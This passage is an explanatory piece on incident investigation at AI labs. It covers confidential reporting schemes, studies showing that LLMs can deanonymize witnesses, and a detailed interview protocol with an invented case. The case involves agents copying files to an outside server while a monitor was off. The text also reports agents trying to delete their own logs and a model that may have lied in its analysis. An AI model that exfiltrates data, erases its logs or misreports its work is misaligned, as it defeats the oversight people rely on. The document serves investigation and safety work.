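An investigator can also try to protect an engineer by hiding her name, so that nobody knows whom to punish. If he knows her name but keeps it confidential, he can question her again, but a court could demand the name. An anonymous report avoids that risk but is harder to check. The best-known reporting schemes in aviation and rail both begin with confidentiality, although people often call them anonymous.

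### NASA's reporting system

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance on the approach to Dulles Airport, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts how the crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976.

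The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, helps to fund the system, but NASA runs it. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that pilots would be reluctant to trust an agency that could punish them. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA an account of an incident or hazard. A strip at the top of the form holds the reporter's name and contact details.
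2. Two analysts with aviation experience read it within five working days. If it describes a serious hazard, they can alert whoever is able to fix it, without identifying the reporter.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify something.
4. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no copy.
5. Analysts remove other identifying details, combine reports of the same event and add the most useful ones to a public database.
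6. NASA destroys the original.

The report therefore starts out confidential and becomes anonymous. Once NASA has returned the strip, it can no longer call or identify the reporter. The current rules, in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), require NASA to remove names "within a timely manner". An earlier version, the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, said this normally took 72 hours if NASA had no further questions.

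Reporters also get some relief from penalties. The FAA cannot use the report against them. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
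- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

Neither the confidentiality nor the relief covers accidents or crimes. NASA sends accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the reporter's name attached. A similar scheme for AI would protect an engineer who dismissed an alert if no incident followed, but perhaps not if a serious one did.

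NASA's aviation safety reporting system received 106,087 reports in 2023 and had received more than 2.3 million in total by April 2026. It received 9,881 that month, according to NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026). The FAA's 2021 rules state that the system's confidentiality has never been broken under NASA. The report counts are good evidence that pilots use the system, but they don't show how much of that use is due to confidentiality, because pilots also want the relief from penalties.

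### The British rail scheme

CIRAS, an independent non-profit founded in 1996, takes safety concerns from British rail staff and other transport workers. CIRAS's *Speak up safely* describes the service as "confidential, not anonymous". CIRAS analysts ask for contact details, then send the concern to the company responsible without anything that could identify the worker. They name a location only if enough people work there. The company investigates and replies, and CIRAS passes the reply to the worker, who can ask further questions.

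Some concerns would identify the worker however CIRAS phrased them. In those cases, its analysts suggest other ways for the worker to raise the concern. An investigator at an AI company should be equally willing to tell an engineer when he can't disguise what she has told him.

According to CIRAS, 69% of its reporters in 2023/24 had first tried their company's own channels, and 73% of reports led to action. Its director, Catherine Baker, said in RailStaff's *Expert commentary* (2026) that people avoided internal channels more often because they doubted anything would happen than because they were afraid. Hiding reporters' names doesn't address that doubt, but sending them the company's answer might, and CIRAS can do this only because it knows whom to contact.

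Both schemes collect voluntary reports of hazards rather than investigating a single known event. NASA does not check whether reports are true, which matters less when fifty pilots complain about the same runway sign. After an AI incident, investigators need answers from particular people, including some who would never volunteer. Their colleagues already know roughly who knows what.

### Does anonymity make people say more?

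Most of the experiments come from surveys. Singer, von Thurn and Miller (1995) combined them in *Confidentiality assurances and response* and found no general benefit from stronger assurances of confidentiality. Assurances improved response slightly when the questions were sensitive. An engineer's account of her own mistake is sensitive, so an assurance might improve her response a little.

A randomised trial, *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, posted questionnaires to 324 male US veterans about sexual assault, combat and mental health, under privacy conditions ranging from potentially identifiable to completely anonymous. Response rates ranged from 56.0% to 63.3% across these conditions, and the differences could easily have been chance. The size of the payment made a clearer difference, with 52.8% replying with a $10 payment and 68.1% with a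 $20 payment. More privacy also did not consistently lead men to disclose more.

Elaborate promises can backfire. Singer, Hippler and Schwarz found in 1992 that people who received a longer assurance of confidentiality expected more threatening questions and were less willing to take part. An engineer who has to read two pages about how the investigator will protect her may reasonably wonder whether talking to him is risky. A short statement of who could learn her name seems safer.

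Survey researchers can also protect people by making each answer ambiguous. In one version of randomised response, each person privately tosses a coin, answers truthfully if it lands heads, and says "yes" if it lands tails. A "yes" then doesn't reveal that person's true answer, but the researcher can estimate how many people would truthfully say "yes". In studies where researchers knew the right answers, 38% of answers were still wrong with such methods, compared with 49% with other methods. The estimates are also imprecise for small groups. If 10 of 40 staff had seen an alert, the estimate could plausibly fall anywhere between zero and 20. It also would not explain why anyone ignored the alert.

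These participants were not risking their careers, and few of them knew the researchers. *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey*, a study of online interviews, describes an exception. One participant left out details because they knew several people at the university running the study, including the person their answer was about. Staff at an AI company are nearly always in that position.

### How a quotation can name its speaker

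Suppose 40 people had access to a model before an incident. Eight of them worked on its evaluation, three of those eight attended the meeting that approved its release, and one of those three objected. The objector speaks to an investigator, who leaves her name out of the report but includes details that make her account useful.

| What the report states about the witness | People who fit |
|---|---|
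| She had access to the model | 40 |
| She worked on the evaluation | 8 |
| She attended the approval meeting | 3 |
| She objected at the meeting | 1 |

The first three details each leave some doubt about who she is, but quoting the objection identifies her. A manager who missed the meeting could work out who she was from the access list and the calendar, and the other two attendees would recognise her words at once. Ordinary facts can easily identify someone when combined in this way. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that postcode, sex and date of birth were together enough to single out about 87% of Americans.

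Someone who objected in a meeting may suffer even if she never spoke to the investigator. If another attendee described her objection, colleagues would probably still assume she was the source. An investigator therefore has to consider the risk to everyone an account describes, as well as to the person who gave it.

A larger group doesn't help if everyone in it said the same thing. "All three attendees thought the evaluation was rushed" reveals what each of them told the investigator.

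### What language models can work out

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, with some identifying details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) gave a language model with web search the 24 interviews in which scientists seemed to mention published work. The model linked six to specific publications, some of them theses, which have a single author. Each interview took about four minutes and cost under $0.50. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen et al., 2026) later identified nine of 33 scientists from the same collection. Anthropic told Li that participants had consented to publication and that it had removed details as a courtesy, not as a privacy safeguard.

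Li noticed that follow-up questions made people easier to identify by drawing out details that were distinctive only in combination. Interviewing witnesses well has the same drawback, because a fuller account is harder to disguise.

Nobody knows for certain who gave Anthropic's interviews, so *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) created 822 artificial ones based on real people with public web pages. The best models named the person in 47–48% of them. When the six strongest set-ups expressed high confidence, they were right 89–97% of the time, so someone looking for a source would know which answers to believe. Wen and Li then masked names and similar details in a sample of the interviews that models had identified. At least one model still identified the person in 85% of them.

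These people had publicised themselves online, so an engineer with little public presence would be harder to find on the web. But her employer could identify her without it, using her calendar, her messages and a short list of suspects.

The closest test of whether a model can identify an anonymous writer from a short list comes from academic publishing. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) gave a model the title and abstract of a paper and five possible authors from the same field. The model chose correctly 42% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing and 11% for 20 human researchers. It dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. At 42% accuracy, an employer who trusted the model would blame the wrong person more often than the right one, so a witness's colleagues are at risk too.

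Writing style is another clue to a source's identity. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, combined measurements of style with a language model's reasoning and identified who wrote news articles with high accuracy. An AI company could compare a quotation with years of its engineers' chat messages.

### Four remedies and what they cost

An investigator can paraphrase what witnesses said, pool their accounts, delay publication or question them through an anonymous channel. Each of these makes witnesses harder to identify but also weakens the investigation.

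| Remedy | Follow-up questions | Corroboration | Fairness to the accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Readers can't ask about the exact words | Readers can't match the words to a message or recording | An accusation may sound more certain than it was |
| Pooled findings | Other investigators don't know whom to ask | Readers can't tell whether the accounts were independent | The accused can't answer each claim separately |
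| Delayed release | Witnesses have forgotten more by the time readers have questions | Companies may have deleted records | The accused may wait years to reply in public |
| Two-way anonymous channel | The witness may never return | The investigator may not know whether she was there | The accused can't point out a witness's grudge |

Rewriting revealing details protects anonymity much better than just removing names. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested both methods on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that a model had already identified. After standard software replaced names and other obvious identifiers, models could still identify 26–40 of the interviews. When a language model instead found and rewrote the revealing details, they could identify at most seven. The rewritten interviews kept 72–76% of the useful information, by the paper's measure.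 The method worked about as well with open-weight models, which an investigator can run without sending testimony to an AI company.

The missing quarter may include what the investigator most needed, such as the "probably" in Daniel's "probably noise". The test also used models searching the web, whereas a colleague who heard the objection would recognise it in almost any wording.

Pooling testimony protects witnesses when several of them made the same point. An investigator might publish only points that at least three people made, but that would leave out the lone objection in the example. Writing "some staff had doubts" would keep the objection but hide whether one person objected or seven.

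Delaying a report helps if the witness has changed jobs or received her shares by the time it appears. But Li warns that identification may become easier with time, as people publish more and models improve. Other companies could also repeat the failure before the report appears. An investigator can reduce that risk by publishing the technical hazard at once and the testimony later, much as NASA sends out alerts without names.

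In a two-way anonymous channel, the witness receives a code instead of giving her name. She uses the code to return to a website, where she can read and answer the investigator's questions. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to offer staff an internal anonymous channel with monthly updates. An outside investigator should run a separate one, and witnesses should avoid using it on a work computer.

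Many people who report anonymously never come back. NAVEX, which sells reporting systems, covers 4,052 organisations in its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026). In the median organisation, 55% of reports in 2025 were anonymous, and the reporter returned at least once in only 31% of those cases, the highest rate in five years. Safecall, a hotline operator, acknowledges in its *Whistleblowing Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) that anonymous reports are harder to investigate and resolve.

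Anonymous reports aren't necessarily less truthful. NAVEX found that web reports were more often anonymous than telephone reports, yet investigators confirmed a larger share of the web reports. But those shares exclude cases that investigators closed for lack of information, as they may do when a reporter never answers their questions.

An investigator who doesn't know who is writing could partly solve this by handing out 40 sealed codes at random to the 40 people with access. Each code would show that the writer was one of the 40 without showing which one, and would make it harder for one person to pose as several. Two writers with different codes might still be repeating the same rumour.

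Anonymous accusations need the most caution. CIRAS acknowledged in a 2016 handbook that it occasionally receives reports that may be malicious, and it trains its analysts to spot them. If an anonymous witness claims that the manager hid an alert, the investigator should look for a record or a second source before publishing the claim, as the Columbia board promised to do with confidential claims. The investigator should also give the manager a chance to reply, but sharing the details may reveal who made the accusation, so the witness should be asked first. If the witness refuses, the investigator can use the claim to guide the search but not as a finding against the manager.

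## How could an interview protocol for an AI lab incident work?

No AI company appears to have published a protocol for interviewing its staff after an incident, but accident investigators have published several. The ten steps below combine their rules with research on memory, and an invented case shows how the steps would work.

An AI company starts a large training run at 20:05 on a Tuesday. A monitor that should catch agents trying to reach the internet has been off since 18:42. On Friday morning, staff discover that agents have been copying files to an outside server, and they stop the run. The company asks an outside evaluator to find out why the run started without the monitor. Four of the five people involved had discussed the monitor at a meeting at 17:00 on Tuesday, but nobody took minutes.

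| Person | Role | What they remember |
|---|---|---|
| Hannah | Engineer who switched the monitor off | Tom asked her to do it "for the run", and Greg agreed at the meeting |
| Tom | Research lead | He wanted it off for a 20-minute speed test |
| Farida | Engineer who built the monitor | She told the meeting it had to be on again before the launch |
| Greg | Manager who approved the run | He never agreed to a launch without it |
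| Luis | Engineer on call that night, not at the meeting | The monitoring page was blank, but Greg had agreed to that |

The next table gives the best support for each step. "Experiment" means that researchers have tested the step or something close to it, though not on AI staff. "Practice" means that investigators use the step, which shows that it is workable but not that it improves testimony. "Judgement" means that the step has neither kind of support.

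| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Preserve records | Practice |
| 2. Collect separate written accounts before any group review | Experiment, mostly with accounts given within an hour |
| 3. Settle and state the legal terms | Practice |
| 4. Choose the interviewers and who may attend | Practice |
| 5. Open the interview | Practice; experiments on rapport disagree |
| 6. Take free recall | Experiment |
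| 7. Probe the decision | Practice, in research on experts |
| 8. Show the logs | Experiment, with students and video |
| 9. Let the witness correct the record | Practice |
| 10. Agree on attribution | Judgement |

### Records and first accounts

On Friday, somebody outside the project copies the monitor's settings and their history, the run's logs, the launch checklist, calendars, messages and a list of everyone who worked on the run. Under NASA's accident rules (2017), the local safety office does this job and controls access to the material until the investigators release it. NASA sites must also choose a storage place in advance and rehearse an investigation. NASA has since revised these rules, according to its *Mishap Program Highlights 2024 Milestones and Improvements* (2025), so details may have changed.

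An AI company should store the copies where neither the project team nor an agent can alter them. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that some agents had tried to delete their own logs, and that most transcripts were missing small pieces, partly because the agents' computing environments had restarted. The company should also save the monitoring page as Luis saw it, because a list of alerts won't show what the screen looked like when there were no alerts.

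On Friday afternoon, before the team meets to discuss the failure, each person writes down on a form what they remember happening, what they expected at the time and how sure they are of each point. They also list whom they have talked to about the monitor since Tuesday and what they have read. The investigators will need this list later to judge whether two accounts are independent.

The U.S. Forest Service's *Accident Investigation Guide* (2005) recommends the same order. Investigators keep witnesses apart while the witnesses write their statements, and anyone who needs group counselling before the investigators arrive writes a statement first.

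Early accounts can also help people remember. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) interviewed 90 adults a week after a mock event. People who had given no early account recalled an average of 38.2 correct details. Those who had answered brief questions ten minutes after the event recalled 52.5 if a person had asked them and 56.7 if a chatbot had. Errors did not differ significantly. This chatbot asked a planned series of questions and stored the answers, unlike the agreeable one that gave people false memories, so a company with few interviewers could reasonably use something like it. But Hannah is recalling a decision from three days ago, so the benefit to her memory may be much smaller.

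Hannah and Farida may also be the people best able to contain the damage. If the repair can't wait half an hour, they should do it first and then list the logs they read. This is a judgement, but a lab would abandon the protocol the first time it delayed an urgent repair.

The U.S. Forest Service later adopted a group method for near misses. Its *Facilitative Learning Analysis Implementation Guide* (2007) describes a facilitated group analysis, and NWCG's *What Is the FLA?*, from a US wildfire training site, presents it as a way to learn from accidents instead of assigning blame. An AI company could also use a group review alone if a monitor had been off for ten minutes and nothing had happened. In the invented case, people disagree about who agreed to what, so they should write their accounts separately before meeting as a group.

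### Legal terms and refusals

The company's lawyers may object to Friday's written accounts, because a court could order the company to hand them over. But if everyone waits a week for legal advice, the five will have talked to each other and read the incident channel.

NASA avoided this delay by treating every written statement from the first 24 hours as privileged, without negotiation. It made an exception when it expected an outside body to run the whole investigation, because it could not be sure of keeping the statements from that body. An AI company likewise can't be sure of keeping statements from state prosecutors or private litigants, and it has no safety privilege. It therefore can't offer NASA's protection, but it can prepare its terms before an incident.

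A one-page notice could state the purpose of the investigation, who will read the accounts, who could force their disclosure, and what the company has promised about dismissal. Staff also need to know which investigation their interview is for. A U.S. Air Force pamphlet distinguishes four kinds of investigation and notes that the NTSB's rules for witnesses differ from those of military investigations.

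Hannah, who has the most to fear, calls one of the independent lawyers the company has arranged for staff on Friday, and writes her account on Saturday morning. She agrees not to discuss the run or read about it until then. The legal advice seems worth a day's delay, though no experiment has compared the loss of memory with the gain in candour.

The investigators also have to decide whom to promise confidentiality. The rules of the DNFSB, the safety board for US defence nuclear sites, require investigators to put such a promise in writing and allow one only when it is needed to get a witness's full cooperation (DNFSB, 2018). But in a group of five, a promise to Hannah alone would suggest to her colleagues that she had something to hide, so it seems better to offer everyone the same terms. Under the DNFSB's rules, the promise covers only what a witness tells the investigator, so if Hannah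 tells Luis the same thing over lunch, he is free to repeat it.

Only one named person should be able to make these promises. The U.S. Marine Corps' *USMC Ground Mishap Investigation Course* allows only the senior member of a safety board to make them, which keeps a well-meaning interviewer from promising more than the board can deliver.

Tom writes a short account on Friday but refuses an interview on his lawyer's advice. The evaluator can't compel him. His employer could order him to attend, but he would then have reason to say as little as possible. The investigators should first ask what worries him, because a different interviewer or a narrower list of topics may be enough. Tom agrees to answer written questions. Written answers are better than none, though his lawyer will probably edit them and the investigators can't see where he hesitates.

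If Tom had refused altogether, the report would need to state that one witness declined and which findings this weakened. It should not treat his refusal as evidence of guilt, since an innocent person might follow the same legal advice. If the company urgently needs technical facts from him, such as which servers the agents could reach, his manager can ask for those separately.

### Who is in the room

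Two people from the evaluator interview Hannah, which is the maximum the Forest Service recommends. One of them knows how training runs work. NASA's investigating teams cannot include anyone in the direct line of management over the activity, and most members must have had no responsibility for it. An engineer from another part of the company could explain the jargon, but then the evaluator could not promise Hannah that her employer would not hear the interview.

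The company wants its lawyer to attend, and it has a legitimate concern that Hannah might reveal trade secrets or what she told its lawyers in a privileged conversation. But she may have to criticise Greg, and the lawyer works for the company that employs them both. The lawyer could instead brief her beforehand on what is privileged and wait outside in case she has a question. If the company insists that the lawyer attend, the evaluator should say so in its report.

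Hannah's own lawyer may attend. The DNFSB's rules set sensible limits. A lawyer may object briefly that a question is outside the scope or that the witness has a legal right not to answer, but may not otherwise interrupt. When the investigators have finished, the lawyer can ask questions to help the witness clarify her answers. Staff who don't want a lawyer could bring a companion who isn't also a witness.

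Investigators disagree about whether to record interviews. The Forest Service records all of them, with the witness's consent. The Marine Corps course advises keeping only written summaries of witness statements, apparently to protect what witnesses said. A summary gives a court less to read, but it can turn Hannah's "I think Greg agreed" into "Greg agreed", and it rarely includes the question that prompted the answer.

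When the dispute is about who said what, recording the interview is worth the risk if the witness agrees. If Hannah objects, the second interviewer can write down the questions and answers as fully as possible. The evaluator must decide whether to record before the interview, because deleting a recording after a court or prosecutor has demanded it could be a crime.

Software can transcribe the recording, but it should run on the evaluator's own computer. If the evaluator uses the company's model through its ordinary service, Hannah's words could end up on her employer's servers. Someone should check the transcript against the audio, especially names, hedges such as "probably", and the difference between "did" and "didn't".

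### Questioning Hannah

Braithwaite (2018), in *10 helpful tips for the most effective accident witness interviewing*, warns that even the word "investigator" can frighten a witness who thinks she may have done something wrong. The interviewers therefore give their names and employer, and explain in ordinary words what they are doing:

> "We want to find out how the run came to start without the monitor, so that it doesn't happen again. We don't decide on discipline. The company has promised in writing not to punish you for what you tell us, unless you lie on purpose. That promise doesn't cover what you did on Tuesday. The two of us will read the transcript, and nobody at your company will, but a court could order us to hand it over. You can skip a question or stop whenever you like. You were there and we weren't, so we'd like you to do most of the talking, and to say 'I don't know' when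 you don't. What would you like to ask us before we start?"

NASA's standard opening also states that the purpose is to find causes, not to place blame, and that testimony is voluntary. But it promises confidentiality only "to the greatest extent permitted by law", and a worried engineer may not know what the law permits, so naming the court is more useful to her, though less reassuring.

Hannah may ask whether she will lose her job. If the interviewers don't know, they should say so and show her what the company has promised. They should repeat the terms at any later interview, as NASA's rules require, because the terms may have changed.

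The interviewers then ask her to think back to Tuesday afternoon and describe everything she remembers, without interrupting her. Their later questions should not supply the answer. These are three they might ask:

| Poor version | Better version | What is wrong with the poor version |
|---|---|---|
| "Did Greg agree at the meeting that the monitor could stay off?" | "What do you remember Greg saying at the meeting, if anything?" | It gives her the answer, the person and the occasion |
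| "Why did you switch off a safety system without approval?" | "When you switched the monitor off, what did you expect to happen next?" | It accuses her, and assumes that she had no approval |
| "Farida says she told you to switch it back on. Did you forget, or did you ignore her?" | "What did anyone say about switching it back on, if anything?" | It reveals another witness's account and offers only two explanations |

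An interviewer can also influence a witness without asking anything. Braithwaite points out that witnesses look for clues about whether they are giving the right answer, and may notice which remarks the interviewer writes down. The second interviewer should therefore take notes steadily, even when Hannah is making small talk.

After her free account, the interviewers use the critical decision method to go through the meeting, the moment she switched the monitor off, and the launch. She says that Tom asked her to switch the monitor off "for the run". An interviewer asks what she took "the run" to mean, and she says the full training run. In his written answers, Tom says he meant the 20-minute test run. Both could be telling the truth, and neither would have found the misunderstanding by insisting on their own version.

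NASA's investigators also ask witnesses what they think caused the accident. The question should come late in the interview, because a witness who has stated a theory may start fitting her memories to it. Hannah suggests that the monitor switch itself back on after an hour unless somebody extends the pause. Her suggestion is worth testing regardless of who is right about the meeting.

The interviewers finish by asking whether they have missed anything and whom else they should talk to. Both questions appear in the *Interview Preparation and Documentation Form* from ABS Group, a risk consultancy. Hannah mentions a contractor who ran the speed test and whose name was not on the company's list.

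### Logs, corrections and names

The interviewers now show Hannah records for the first time, starting with her own messages from Tuesday. At 18:50 she wrote to Greg, "Monitor's off, speed is back to normal." He replied with a thumbs-up at 18:58.

Hannah wrote that Greg agreed at the meeting. The ABS form advises interviewers to explore such differences without confronting the witness. An interviewer might say, "Your note mentions the meeting, and this message is from later that evening. What does it bring back?" Hannah reads the message and realises that she remembers the thumbs-up, but nothing Greg said at the meeting.

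The Forest Service also leaves photographs and diagrams until the end of an interview and advises investigators not to reveal what they have discovered. Under this protocol, the interviewer departs from that advice by showing Hannah the messages she had seen before the incident, but withholds her colleagues' accounts and the company's timeline.

Published rules differ on whether Hannah can then check her transcript. NASA's rules don't allow witnesses a copy of a confidential statement, because the agency can't control what happens to it afterwards. The DNFSB lets witnesses inspect their transcript for errors while an investigator is present. The DNFSB's approach suits an AI company better, because Hannah can correct mistakes without taking home a document her employer might ask to see.

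She adds a dated correction about the thumbs-up, and the original sentence stays in the file.

Before she leaves, she and the interviewers agree on how the report will refer to her. Calling her "an engineer" won't conceal her identity, because everyone at the company knows who switched the monitor off. The interviewers should tell her so, and show her any quotation they want to use. She can correct a quotation or ask them to paraphrase it, but she can't veto a finding.

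Interviewers can sometimes check a witness's claim themselves and publish the result without citing the witness. Luis tells them that the monitoring page looks the same when the monitor is off as when it has found nothing. They switch off a test copy of the monitor, confirm that he is right and report what they saw. The Columbia board took the same approach to confidential testimony.

### Comparing the accounts

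METR's experience suggests that investigators should not leave this stage to AI. Its investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse more than a thousand transcripts, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that METR did not catch for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis.

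METR had too much material to read by hand, but both interviewers in the invented case can read everything. Their four two-hour interviews come to about 70,000 words, roughly the length of a book. A model could still help them search for every mention of the thumbs-up, as long as a person reads each passage in context. They should not use the model whose training run they are investigating.

The investigators then list the disputed claims. They start the table with the written accounts, before anyone has corrected anything:

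| Claim | Who supports it, and how they know | Who disputes it | Contact between witnesses | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom wanted the monitor off for the whole run | Hannah, who heard him at the meeting | Tom | Hannah and Tom argued about it on Friday morning | None |
| Farida told the meeting that the monitor had to be on for the launch | Farida, who says she said it; Tom, who says he heard it | Nobody, but Hannah doesn't remember it | Farida and Tom discussed it at lunch on Friday | None |
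| Greg agreed to run without the monitor | Hannah, who says she heard him; Luis, who heard it from Hannah | Greg | Hannah told Luis on Wednesday, when he asked about the blank page | Thumbs-up at 18:58 |

Counting two witnesses against one on the third claim ignores how Luis learned of it. To see how much this matters, suppose that before hearing anyone, the investigators think it equally likely that Greg did or did not agree, so the odds are 1 to 1.

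They judge that Hannah would be three times as likely to give her account if Greg had agreed as if he had not. Her account therefore favours the claim 3 to 1. If Luis had heard Greg agree for himself, and his account were equally strong, the investigators could multiply the two:

1 × 3 × 3 = 9, or odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

But Luis is repeating what Hannah told him, and he would probably do so whether or not it was true. Say he would give his account 90% of the time if Greg had agreed and 75% of the time if he had not. Dividing 90 by 75 gives 1.2, so his account adds only 1.2 to 1:

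1 × 3 × 1.2 = 3.6, or odds of 3.6 to 1, a probability of about 78%.

Hannah's account alone would have given 75%. Luis's added about three percentage points, because he might have known of a reason to doubt her.

Greg's denial is also evidence, though he has a motive to deny agreeing whether or not he did. If he would deny it 90% of the time when he hadn't agreed and 60% of the time when he had, his denial multiplies the odds that he agreed by two-thirds, which lowers them to 2.4 to 1, or about 71%. This calculation starts at odds of 1 to 1. If managers at this company had agreed to only one such request in five, the investigators should start at 1 to 4, and the same evidence would leave the claim less likely than not.

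The multiplication is sound, but every input is a judgement, so investigators should not report "71%" as a measurement. The exercise is useful because it makes them ask how each witness knows what they say they know, and whether a second account would have been different if the claim were false.

Hannah then corrects her account. She no longer remembers Greg agreeing at the meeting, and what she told Luis probably came from Greg's thumbs-up too. Her account and Luis's now both depend on that thumbs-up, which the investigators can see for themselves and should count only once. When they show Greg the message he was replying to, he says he thought it was about the speed test. He might have sent the same thumbs-up whichever way he understood the message, so the thumbs-up gives little reason to prefer either version.

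The report can therefore state that, more than an hour before the launch, Greg acknowledged a message that the monitor was off, but not that he knew it would stay off. It can also state that Hannah and Tom gave the word "run" different meanings, that nothing switched the monitor back on, and that the page Luis was watching looked normal. The company can fix the last two problems without establishing what Greg knew.
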